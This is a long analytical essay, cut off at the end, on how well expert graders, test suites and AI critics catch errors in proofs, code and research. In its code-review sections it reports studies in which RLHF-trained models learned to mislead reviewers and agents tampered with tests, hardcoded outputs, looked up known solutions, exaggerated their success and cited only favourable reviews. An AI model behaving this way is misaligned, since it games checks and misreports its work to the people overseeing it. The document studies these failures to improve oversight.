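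Suppose a wrong assessment would take a year to refute on average, with the same chance of refutation each week. If the laboratory decides after six weeks, the chance that someone will have refuted it by then is about 11%. Waiting six months raises the chance to 39%. If more reviewers also halved the average time to refutation, the chance at six months would be 63%. More than a third of wrong assessments would still be unrefuted when the laboratory decides, and the reviewers would help less if they shared the original team's blind spots.

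Deployment needn't be irreversible, since a laboratory can release a system to a few users, watch how it behaves and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This should work for faults that show up early as small failures, such as a tendency to invent sources. It works less well for a system that behaves acceptably until it has the access or ability to do serious damage, because that damage may be the first clear evidence against the assessment. Withdrawing the system would not undo the damage, whereas OpenAI could withdraw its three manuscripts by posting a notice on each.

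## Do experts agree enough to supply the right answer?

Until an error comes to light, an expert's opinion is usually the nearest thing to a right answer. For example, someone measuring how often reviewers accept bad policy memos can't look up which memos are bad, so they have to ask experts to judge the same memos and count every disagreement with the experts as a reviewer's mistake. This works only if different experts would mostly give the same verdicts, so researchers often have two experts judge some of the work and report how often the two agree.

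### What the 90.4% measures

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and reached the same verdict on 90.4% of those. The paper lists this agreement rate as the human score in a table of grading accuracy, next to 89.3% for GPT-5. But a judge's accuracy can be higher than 90.4%, because when two judges disagree about whether a proof is correct, one of them is still right.

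The paper estimates that accuracy by assuming that the judges err independently and equally often. If each is wrong with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement}=(1-p)^2+p^2.$$

Agreement of 90.4% then implies that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, and agreement of 75% would imply about 15%. GPT-5 can still be compared with the human judges, because its score is also a rate of agreement with human labels, some of which are wrong. Under the same assumptions, GPT-5 would be right about 94% of the time and a human judge about 95%.

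A judge who errs on 5% of all proofs can accept more than 5% of the wrong ones. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, which leads to accepting wrong proofs. If the judges made no other kind of mistake, then in half of the disagreements, or 4.8% of all proofs, the second judge would have accepted a wrong proof that the first rejected. Judges rejected about 57% of the corpus, so the second judge would have accepted about 8% of the wrong proofs (4.8 divided by 57).

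Finer grades leave more room for disagreement. Two annotators graded the 48 flawed olympiad proofs for Ospanov and colleagues, marking each out of seven. They gave the same mark to 58% of the proofs, and were within one mark on 85% and within two on 94%. Ma and colleagues had more than one expert grade 41% of their proofs, and report that the experts were within one mark of each other on 87.5% of those.

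### Agreement by luck

Two graders who give almost everything the same grade will often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

Kappa is 0 if graders agree only as often as they would by handing out their usual mix of grades at random, and 1 if they always agree. In a weighted kappa, a disagreement of five marks also counts much more than a disagreement of one.

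Ospanov and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.76. They also had pairs of experts grade a sample of proofs in which a language model had planted the errors. These experts gave identical marks less often, in 51% of cases, but were never more than one mark apart, and their kappa was slightly higher at 0.78.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts who labelled AI systems' scientific work agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was low because most of the labels were "correct". Two people who each mark a random 95% of items "correct" will agree on about 90% of them. Such high agreement is therefore weak evidence that the experts would notice a fault.

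A low kappa doesn't prove that experts are guessing, because kappa can be low when one answer is rare. Annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) answered yes to one question in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa for that question was 0.41, but a measure less affected by how rare an answer is gave 0.85. With only 100 texts and few positive labels, changing one label can also shift a coefficient like kappa a lot, as *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) points out.

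### Mathematicians with different standards

The judges of the Open Proof Corpus worked from written guidelines on how much a correct proof may leave out. Without such guidelines, mathematicians may apply different standards. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether a supposed proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely to accept the proof than pure mathematicians. Those who accepted it usually kept to their verdict even after seeing a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

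That last finding is troubling because it suggests that the mathematicians differed over what a proof needs. If a judge had only overlooked an error, pointing it out should have ended the disagreement, but it mostly didn't.

Inglis and colleagues concluded that mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity. Giaquinto (2016), in *Mathematical proof*, a talk at Oxford, objected that the data don't rule out an objective standard. Their conclusion is also a lot to draw from one argument, since how much a calculus proof may leave out depends on its intended readers.

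Other studies found more agreement when the argument was ordinary. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (2019), Weber and Czocher showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians and found a strong consensus that the typical ones were valid. The mathematicians split over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and knew that many colleagues might not share their view. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) describes an earlier study by Inglis and Alcock in which every mathematician rejected the arguments that contained clear mistakes, while undergraduates did so about half the time. The two groups didn't differ significantly on arguments of debatable validity. Expertise seems to help much more with finding clear errors than with deciding borderline cases.

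Experts also differ in the marks they give. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (2016), four mathematicians marked students' elementary proofs out of 10, and their marks for several differed by at least three points. They agreed that logical correctness was among the most important qualities of a proof.

Written rules can settle a borderline case, but the verdict depends on which rules are used. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two grading policies, one for olympiad solutions and one for expert-level proofs. Suppose a solution states a lemma, sketches a sensible route to it and leaves out a difficult derivation. The olympiad policy treats the omission as substantial. The expert-level policy treats it as minor unless somebody finds a specific reason why the route fails. The same verdicts from a grader could therefore have a high false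 acceptance rate under the olympiad policy and a low one under the expert-level policy.

Referees often rate research-level proofs differently. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* took 16 test proofs from First Proof's second round, keeping only solutions on which the referees agreed. This removed 13 or 14 of the roughly 30 solutions it considered. Referees chose among four ratings, so some of these disagreements may not have been about the mathematics. Abouzaid and colleagues describe one solution that two referees considered correct, though one called it essentially flawless and the other returned it for minor revisions.

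In a harder case, the referees debated whether a solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection. The solution relied on a claim that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true and agreed that proving it would take substantial work. They disagreed only about how to classify a proof with this gap.

### How disagreements about proofs end

Disagreements about a proof usually end when somebody points out an error that the other side accepts, or when the author supplies the missing argument. Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that experts quickly came to believe the proof was basically correct because of its high-level ideas, long before they could check the details. The details turned out to contain a serious gap. Wiles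 and Richard Taylor repaired it in 1994, which settled any dispute about the proof.

Formalisation can help when referees can't reach a verdict. Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. They reported being 99% certain that the proof was correct, but they couldn't check all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project that completed a formal proof in 2014.

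The dispute over the abc conjecture has lasted much longer. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with *a* + *b* = *c*, and limits how far all three can be built from high powers of small primes. Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a claimed proof in 2012, in four papers totaling more than 500 pages that rest on a theory he had largely developed alone. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with him in Kyoto in March 2018 and left convinced that the proof had a gap at one corollary in the third paper. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory by treating some objects as identical when it treats them as distinct. His institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but most number theorists outside a small circle remained unpersuaded.

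Both sides could name the disputed step, but that wasn't enough to produce agreement. They also had no neutral way to decide who counts as an expert. Most people who have spent years on the theory accept Mochizuki's proof, but most number theorists don't. If expertise requires mastering the theory, defenders can disqualify critics who haven't, and if it doesn't, defenders can say that the judges never understood what they were judging. In 2025 Mochizuki supported formalising the theory in Lean. Mathematicians at least have the option of checking a proof by computer, whereas two schools of economists who disagree about a memo have no program that both would trust to settle the dispute.

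### Reviewers of papers, code and policy

In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested their reviewers by sending 166 submissions to two separate committees. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. They agreed on 74% of the papers, but each committee rejected about half of those the other accepted. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%, and a different committee would again have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

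Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, later checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. They report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that reviewers' quality scores for the accepted papers had no correlation with citations. Citations are a poor measure of quality, but after seven years there still wasn't much evidence that one committee had been right.

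Journal reviewers agree no better. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) combined 48 studies of journal peer review, covering more than 19,000 manuscripts, and found an average kappa of 0.17. The table compares this with agreement among the proof graders. Values marked "about" are calculated from the published rates of agreement and acceptance.

| Work and verdict | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Competition proofs, correct or incorrect (*The Open Proof Corpus*) | 90.4% | about 0.80 |
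| Competition proofs, marks from 0 to 7 (Ospanov and colleagues) | 58% exact | 0.76 (weighted) |
| NeurIPS papers in 2014, accept or reject | 74% | about 0.33 |
| NeurIPS papers in 2021, accept or reject | 77% | about 0.35 |
| Journal manuscripts, meta-analysis | varies | 0.17 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the domains. A conference committee judges whether papers are right, but it also has to pick roughly the best quarter, and many papers close to the cut-off are about equally good. Reviewers might agree much more on whether a paper's main conclusion follows from its data.

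Evidence on code and policy is harder to compare. Hirao and colleagues, in *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2020), studied proposed changes to OpenStack and Qt, two large software projects. Between 15% and 37% of the changes that received several scores had both positive and negative ones. These reviewers could see each other's scores, so independent reviewers might disagree more. For policy, Gordon and Dahl (2013) examined how a panel of leading economists answered short questions. The economists came close to consensus on questions with a large body of research and disagreed more on those with little. But it is much easier to agree with one sentence about a tax than to agree on whether a twenty-page memo justifies the tax.

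Experts sometimes agree even on fuzzy questions. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, asked 38 mathematicians to compare proofs of the same proposition by how well they explained it, and found extremely high agreement. Comparing may be easier than grading, and pooling many people's judgements reduces the effect of individual quirks. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, single grades had a reliability of 0.57, where 1 is perfect, while panel averages reached 0.80 on a similar measure.

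### Experts who are wrong together

Pooling expert judgments doesn't remove a mistake that every expert makes. High agreement doesn't rule out such a mistake either, because the 5% error rate was calculated from 90.4% agreement on the assumption that experts err independently. Suppose instead that all experts make the same mistake on some share of the work and err independently on the rest. The table shows how often each expert would then be wrong.

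| Share of work on which all experts make the same mistake | Each expert's error rate at 90.4% agreement | At 75% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 15% | 25% |
| 20% | 25% | 36% |

The agreement rate sets a lower limit on the experts' error rate but no useful upper limit. If there is a right answer, one of the two experts is wrong whenever they disagree, so 90.4% agreement means an average error rate of at least 4.8%. But even if their errors are independent, the same agreement rate would result if each expert were wrong about 5% of the time or about 95% of the time. We can reject the higher figure only because we already believe the experts are competent. That belief is well supported for olympiad proofs, where experts reliably catch clear mistakes, but much less so for ten-year policy forecasts.

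Experts can make the same mistake for several reasons. Those who trusted Wiles's first version relied on the same high-level ideas, so their agreement was little evidence that the details were correct. Reputation can also sway many readers the same way. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* reports interviews in which nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they believed a mathematician or a student had written them.

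AI judges can also share mistakes, so their agreement does not by itself confirm that a proof is correct. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that scored 30 out of 42 at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The system's own verifier gave credit to its proofs for problems 3 and 6 during the contest, and a separate jury of models did the same afterwards. The official human graders caught errors that the models had missed and awarded each proof one point out of seven.

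### A false acceptance rate with an unreliable answer key

If the second NeurIPS committee's decisions in 2014 are taken as correct, the first committee wrongly accepted 22 of the 123 papers that the second rejected, a false acceptance rate of about 18%. Those 22 were half of the papers it accepted. Swapping the committees gives nearly the same result. An AI reviewer with a false acceptance rate of 18% might therefore be as good as a committee of experts, while a rate of 5% might mainly reflect that it had learned one committee's preferences.

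Where there is a right answer, independent expert errors usually make a good reviewer look worse. For example, suppose half of 1,000 research reports are flawed, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the sound reports and 10% of the flawed ones. If experts mislabel a random 15% of the reports, they will call 500 flawed, including 75 that are sound. Of those 500, the reviewer will accept about 43 of the 425 that are flawed and 68 of the 75 that are sound. The measured false acceptance rate is 22%, more than twice the true rate of 10%.

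Researchers can reduce this noise by keeping only the reports on which two experts agree. If each expert independently mislabels 15% of reports, only about 3% of the remaining labels would be wrong. But this discards about a quarter of the reports, probably including many of the hardest, and researchers can learn little about the discarded reports from the measured rate.

Shared errors have the opposite effect, and a second expert doesn't help. Suppose that 100 of the 500 flawed reports contain a fault that neither the experts nor the reviewer can see. The experts label these reports sound and get everything else right. The reviewer accepts all 100, along with 40 of the other 400 flawed reports. The true rate of false acceptance is 28%, but the measured rate is 40 out of 400, or 10%, and the experts agree perfectly. If training on such labels then raised the number of reports with the invisible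 fault from 100 to 250 of the 500, the true rate would climb to 55% while the measured rate stayed at 10%.

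## Does code review behave like proof grading?

Code review falls somewhere between grading proofs and judging advice. Unlike a policy memo, a program can be run to see what it does. Tests can therefore do part of the review mechanically, by running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. But deciding whether a change is secure, well designed and easy to maintain still takes judgement.

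### One pull request

Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which shows reviewers every line it adds or removes. Suppose an AI agent submits one that adds a button to a public library's website, letting readers download a list of the books they have borrowed. The change passes all the tests. The table shows five faults it might still contain and how each could be discovered.

| Fault | Tests | A reviewer | Later use |
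|---|---|---|---|
| Names with accents come out garbled | Find it if somebody included such a name | May well miss it | Readers complain within days |
| Readers can see each other's lists by changing a number in the web address | Find it only if somebody thought of trying this | Finds it by asking who is allowed to see a list | May reveal nothing until somebody exploits it |
| The download fails for readers with thousands of loans | Find it only with a test account that large | May suspect it | Reveals it when such a reader tries |
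| The code copies the rules for due dates instead of using the existing ones | Miss it, because the dates are right today | Finds it if she knows the project | Reveals it when the library changes the rules and one copy stays the same |
| The site now keeps records that the library had promised to delete | Miss it, unless somebody wrote a test for the promise | Finds it if she knows about the promise | May reveal it through a complaint, or never |

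A single run of the code can prove any of the first three faults, just as one bad step is enough to invalidate a proof, but somebody has to think of the right input. The second fault can go unnoticed through years of use, since vulnerabilities in large open-source projects last about four years on average. Whether the copied rules are bad enough to reject the change depends on the project's standards, and two maintainers could reasonably disagree.

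Tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose, whereas a Lean proof covers every case of its theorem. If a faulty program gives wrong results on a share *q* of all inputs, its chance of passing *n* tests with randomly chosen inputs is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

A program that fails on one input in ten has a 73% chance of passing three tests on random inputs, but less than a 3% chance of passing 34. If it fails on one input in a hundred, it has a 71% chance of passing all 34. Good testers do better because they try unusual inputs on purpose. But if a model has learned to pass the kinds of tests that people usually write, its remaining errors will tend to be on inputs those tests don't cover.

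### Training a model on what reviewers check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports the main experiment on this question, which used models that were small even then. It tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce work that people rate highly, makes the model's errors harder to spot. During this training, an automatic score usually stands in for people's ratings. The experiment covered reading comprehension and programming.

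| | Reading comprehension | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| The model's task | Choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, and argue for the choice | Write a Python program that solves a set problem |
| Reward in training | A score from a model that imitates human judgements | Passing the two simplest tests for the problem |
| Reviewers | 35 experienced readers, such as teachers and editors | 10 students with Python experience |
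| Time limit | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Right answer | The choice of several people without a time limit | Passing all the problem's tests, 34 on average |
| False acceptance rate before training | 41.0% or 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False acceptance rate after training | 65.1% or 70.2% | 47.9% |

Reading comprehension has two figures because Wen and colleagues tried two scoring models. One was trained on judgements of similar arguments, and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. In each setup, the reviewers judged work on 250 questions without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after training. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions doesn't explain the increase.

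Training raised reviewers' approval rate for the work by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved its accuracy. With the first scoring model, reviewers misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance.

In a pilot study, the programming reviewers wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The training reward imitated this habit, and the model learned to exploit it. One of its faulty programs passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set. A program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the full set, but such programs typically failed the reviewer's first test.

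The misleading programs also tended to be harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled branches, so reviewers had to rely more on their tests. They contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the results.

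Reviewers accepted fewer wrong programs than wrong answers to questions about a passage, but this doesn't show that running the code helped them catch errors. The code reviewers also had more time and different skills, and they judged work from a different model. Their tests may even have given them false confidence.

As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for being right. Those models became more accurate and misled reviewers much less, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem.

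### How much of the result survives

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the experiment's code and found serious problems in the reading half. The scoring model never received the passage, so it could not check whether an answer was right. The model in training received only the beginning of the passage, which wasn't enough to answer the question in about 86–88% of cases. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could improve its score mainly by making its answers sound convincing.

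Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reading setups, using the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. The newer model may explain part of this change. When they gave it the shortened passages, its accuracy stayed near chance, but it still didn't gain reward while becoming less accurate.

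According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic for human review. Reviewers do often judge long documents they haven't read in full. But a developer would normally make sure a model can see the text it has to answer questions about, so I wouldn't use the reading figures to predict what ordinary training does.

The programming result is more reliable, though nobody has repeated the experiment with its flaws fixed. Training cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens (words or fragments of words). That limit may have encouraged dense code, which makes the finding about readability less certain. But the reward came from running real tests, and the model learned to pass human-written tests.

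Together, the two studies suggest that rewarding a model for approval misleads reviewers most when the model can't do the task. Being right is a good way to win approval, but a model that can't find the right answer can only try to persuade. Chandna and colleagues doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect usually is, though they don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

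### AI critics and their false alarms

An AI critic reads a program and lists possible problems for the reviewer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic trained at OpenAI. The researchers needed programs with known errors, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and describe each one. They could then count how often a critique mentioned the bug.

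CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the humans had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the AI critiques to the human ones in 63% of cases.

But the critic invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. Reviewers who worked with it wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone, and raised fewer false alarms than the critic alone. The researchers could adjust how many problems the critic listed. A longer list caught more bugs but contained more false alarms, and the researchers didn't know which balance was best.

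That balance depends on how long it takes to check a complaint. Suppose a critic makes four comments on each of 100 pull requests, and 40 of the 400 comments describe real bugs. At five minutes per comment, a reviewer needs about 33 hours to check them all, or 50 minutes for each real bug. If the critic supplies an input that makes the program fail, the reviewer can run it in seconds, but the reviewer has no such quick test for a complaint that the design will cause trouble in two years.

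McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly non-code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". A person checked each case where the critic reported a problem, and in 24% of them the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, but the critic did find errors that a human reviewer had accepted.

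The experiments used short programs and no multi-file projects. The researchers point out that real bugs can be spread over many lines and hard to pin down. The results are encouraging for a critic that reads one function, but the experiments didn't test how well a critic would review a change to a large project.

### Patches that pass and tests that shouldn't count

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent writes a patch for a problem, and the patch counts as a solution if it passes the tests. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked whether the projects would want those patches. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

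The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. Even with this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge.

Some of the rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. Others were for patches that broke other code or didn't fix the original problem, so the tests had missed plain errors as well as matters of judgement.

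These figures don't measure the best the models could have done. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

Tests can also reject good code. Suppose a maintainer fixed a bug by adding a function called "clean_name" and wrote a test that calls it. An agent that fixes the same bug without a function of that name will fail the test. OpenAI found such problems in its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark. OpenAI explains that maintainers write tests to check one specific change, not to define what any correct solution must do.

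Earlier that year, OpenAI had audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

METR found much less of this. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and judged that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one. Both results can be right, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, where flawed tests are most likely to turn up, and a test that would reject some correct solution might not have rejected the patches that METR's models wrote. Also, 27 is a small sample.

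Lean accepts any valid proof of the formal statement, however unusual, whereas code tests can reject valid solutions. Training a model on such tests rewards it for guessing what the tests' author had in mind.

### Agents that game the tests

The programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had errors that the tests didn't cover. An agent with access to a computer can also tamper with the tests themselves. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects many recent cases. Agents have written programs that return the expected results without doing the work, interfered with the tests, or looked up published solutions. Some did so despite instructions not to.

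Such cases can make up a large share of apparent successes. Rogero cites a study in which Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro problems. An AI auditor, which may have made mistakes, judged that in 63% of the successful attempts the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Looking up a published fix would be sensible in ordinary work, but here it makes the score a poor guide to how the model would handle a new problem.

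The survey found that more capable models gamed tests more often on some benchmarks and less often on another. Making tests harder to exploit usually helps, although agents blocked from using one exploit may look for another.

This behaviour also occurs in real coding sessions. Rogero reports that Transluce, a research organisation, studied transcripts of such sessions and found many in which an agent exaggerated its success or weakened the checks on its work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained severe cases. Ryan Greenblatt uses the term "apparent-success-seeking" for making work look successful instead of making it succeed. Passing tests are therefore good evidence for a reviewer only if the agent couldn't change the tests or find out the expected answers.

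### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at one software company as AI came to write most of its code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

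By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. AI reviewers took over much of the work.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

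These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. Of every 100 pull requests the company handled before, 11 had no human review. With 310 pull requests at the later rates, about 99 would have none. Reviewers would comment on 65 instead of 39, but the number without any human comment would grow from 61 to 245.

The available measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say these measures miss many defects and maintainability problems.

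I think this caution is right. People undo a change only after they notice something wrong, and fewer people were reading the code. The data also end ten months after the company set its goal, and some faults stay hidden for years. Even if the *share* of faulty changes stayed the same, 3.1 times as many changes would introduce about 3.1 times as many faults.

People also remained a bottleneck. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, after allowing for size. This was one company with unusually generous access to AI tools, so others may see a smaller shift. Researchers are also only beginning to evaluate the AI reviewers that made the shift possible, according to He and colleagues.

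### What running a program changes

The lesson about selecting for hidden errors applies to code more clearly than the other five lessons from proofs. Such selection needs a fallible check and a reward for passing it, and code has both. The check can be a reviewer, a test suite or a reviewer who trusts the test suite. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues directly supports applying this lesson to code. The unmergeable patches are weaker evidence, because METR didn't test whether training caused their faults.

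Agents also present failed coding work as finished, as the Transluce transcripts show. Running the program exposes the crudest failures, such as an immediate crash. A program that works in a demonstration but fails on inputs nobody tried is more likely to go undetected.

Presentation still sways code reviewers, though perhaps differently. Proof graders give too much credit to polished arguments, whereas some of the misleading programs were messy, and reviewers who couldn't follow them fell back on simple tests. Aids can cause errors in both domains. A reference solution made several proof graders too generous, and an AI critic can lead a code reviewer to look for bugs that don't exist, though the reviewer can check by running the program.

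Reading code step by step matters less when a test can show that a program fails before anyone knows which line caused the failure. It still matters for faults that the tests miss, but none of these experiments compares reading code in pieces with reading it whole. They also don't show whether training a model to write code that people can easily check would make it less accurate. The programs that Wen and colleagues studied suggest only that rewarding a model for passing simple tests can make its code harder to read.

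The lesson about formalisation changes most in code review. Flattering comments and confident explanations don't affect a test's result, just as they don't affect Lean's, but a pass shows only that the program gave the expected result on one input. If all the tests of the library's download button use one reader's account, they can all pass even when anyone else with an account can read the same list.

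## What happens when research reports and policy advice are convincing but wrong?

Research is harder to check than a program but easier to check than a policy memo, because some of it produces a number that a machine can verify and some of it ends in a conclusion that people can only argue about.

### Three ways to judge research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, reviewers check whether a precise measure improved, such as how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) succeed. In normal science, reviewers ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean, but new experiments can prove their answers wrong. The third kind, conceptual research, includes philosophy, futurism and some political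 debate, and people have to evaluate it mainly by "just thinking about it" and arguing.

Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because people have strong methods for checking it. The classification depends on how people can evaluate the work, not on how much insight it took to produce. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. A forecast for 2040 does count, even though it has a right answer, because nobody knows that answer when they need to judge the forecast.

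A single report can contain all three kinds. Suppose a laboratory reports that its model's rate of false answers fell from 12% to 8%, that a change in training caused the fall, and that the model is now safe to use without supervision. A program can recount the false answers if somebody has marked them. Another experiment can test whether the change in training caused the fall. Assessing the safety claim requires combining different kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk, which Carlsmith considers at least partly conceptual work.

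The categories matter because two pieces of work can be equally hard to verify for different reasons. A thousand-page proof takes a very long time to read, which Lean can help with. Lean can't help verify a forecast for 2040, even if the forecast fits on one page. Someone deciding how much reviewing to pay for may only need to know how hard the work is to verify. But to know whether a finding about proofs applies to the forecast, one has to know why the forecast is hard to check.

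Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical research, partly because scientists have a good record of judging it. The poor replication record of psychology and preclinical cancer research suggests that this optimism is less justified in some fields than in others. He is more worried about conceptual research, where disagreements persist and people often can't show who was right.

### Agents that did the engineering

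In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked people who had written those papers to grade the results. The findings weren't yet online, so the agents couldn't look them up. One question concerned the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was set up for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and credits for running experiments.

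The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. But the experts gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Both agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the human authors' first ideas. But they tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and dropped them when the tests failed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

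These badly supported papers didn't convince the experts, so the test can't show how often a reviewer with only an afternoon would have accepted them. The experts had spent months on the same questions, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample, although an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

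The agents' first submissions were so hard to read that the researchers asked for a rewrite. That step resembles the version of the prover-verifier game in which one model finds a solution and another translates it for the reader. Even after the rewrite, David Africa, who graded the personas paper, found it "dense and heavily hedged". But a single instruction to write clearly is very different from training a model to be checkable, so the experiment doesn't show what such training would achieve or what drawbacks it would have.

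### Fifteen reviews and one kind reviewer

The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers while they worked. One reviewer was a separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, although its usual verdict of "weak reject" was milder than the experts'. The other, an outside reviewing tool, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

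Citing only the most favourable of several reviews has the same effect as picking the best-looking of several proofs. If three reviewers each accept 20% of bad papers, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one accepts a given bad paper is 49% ($1-0.8^3$). A reader who sees only the favourable review cannot correct for this.

The model's reviews of its own work contained many of the criticisms that the experts later made. One review included essentially Nguyen's objection, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't show that nothing would work. But the reviews listed such fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents treated them all much alike, adding caveats and narrowing their claims even when they should have started again.

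Checking work in parts seems to reveal errors here too, but somebody still had to decide which errors were fatal. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that both papers deserved rejection, so the result doesn't rule out that the AI reviewers simply reject everything.

### When a benchmark keeps the score

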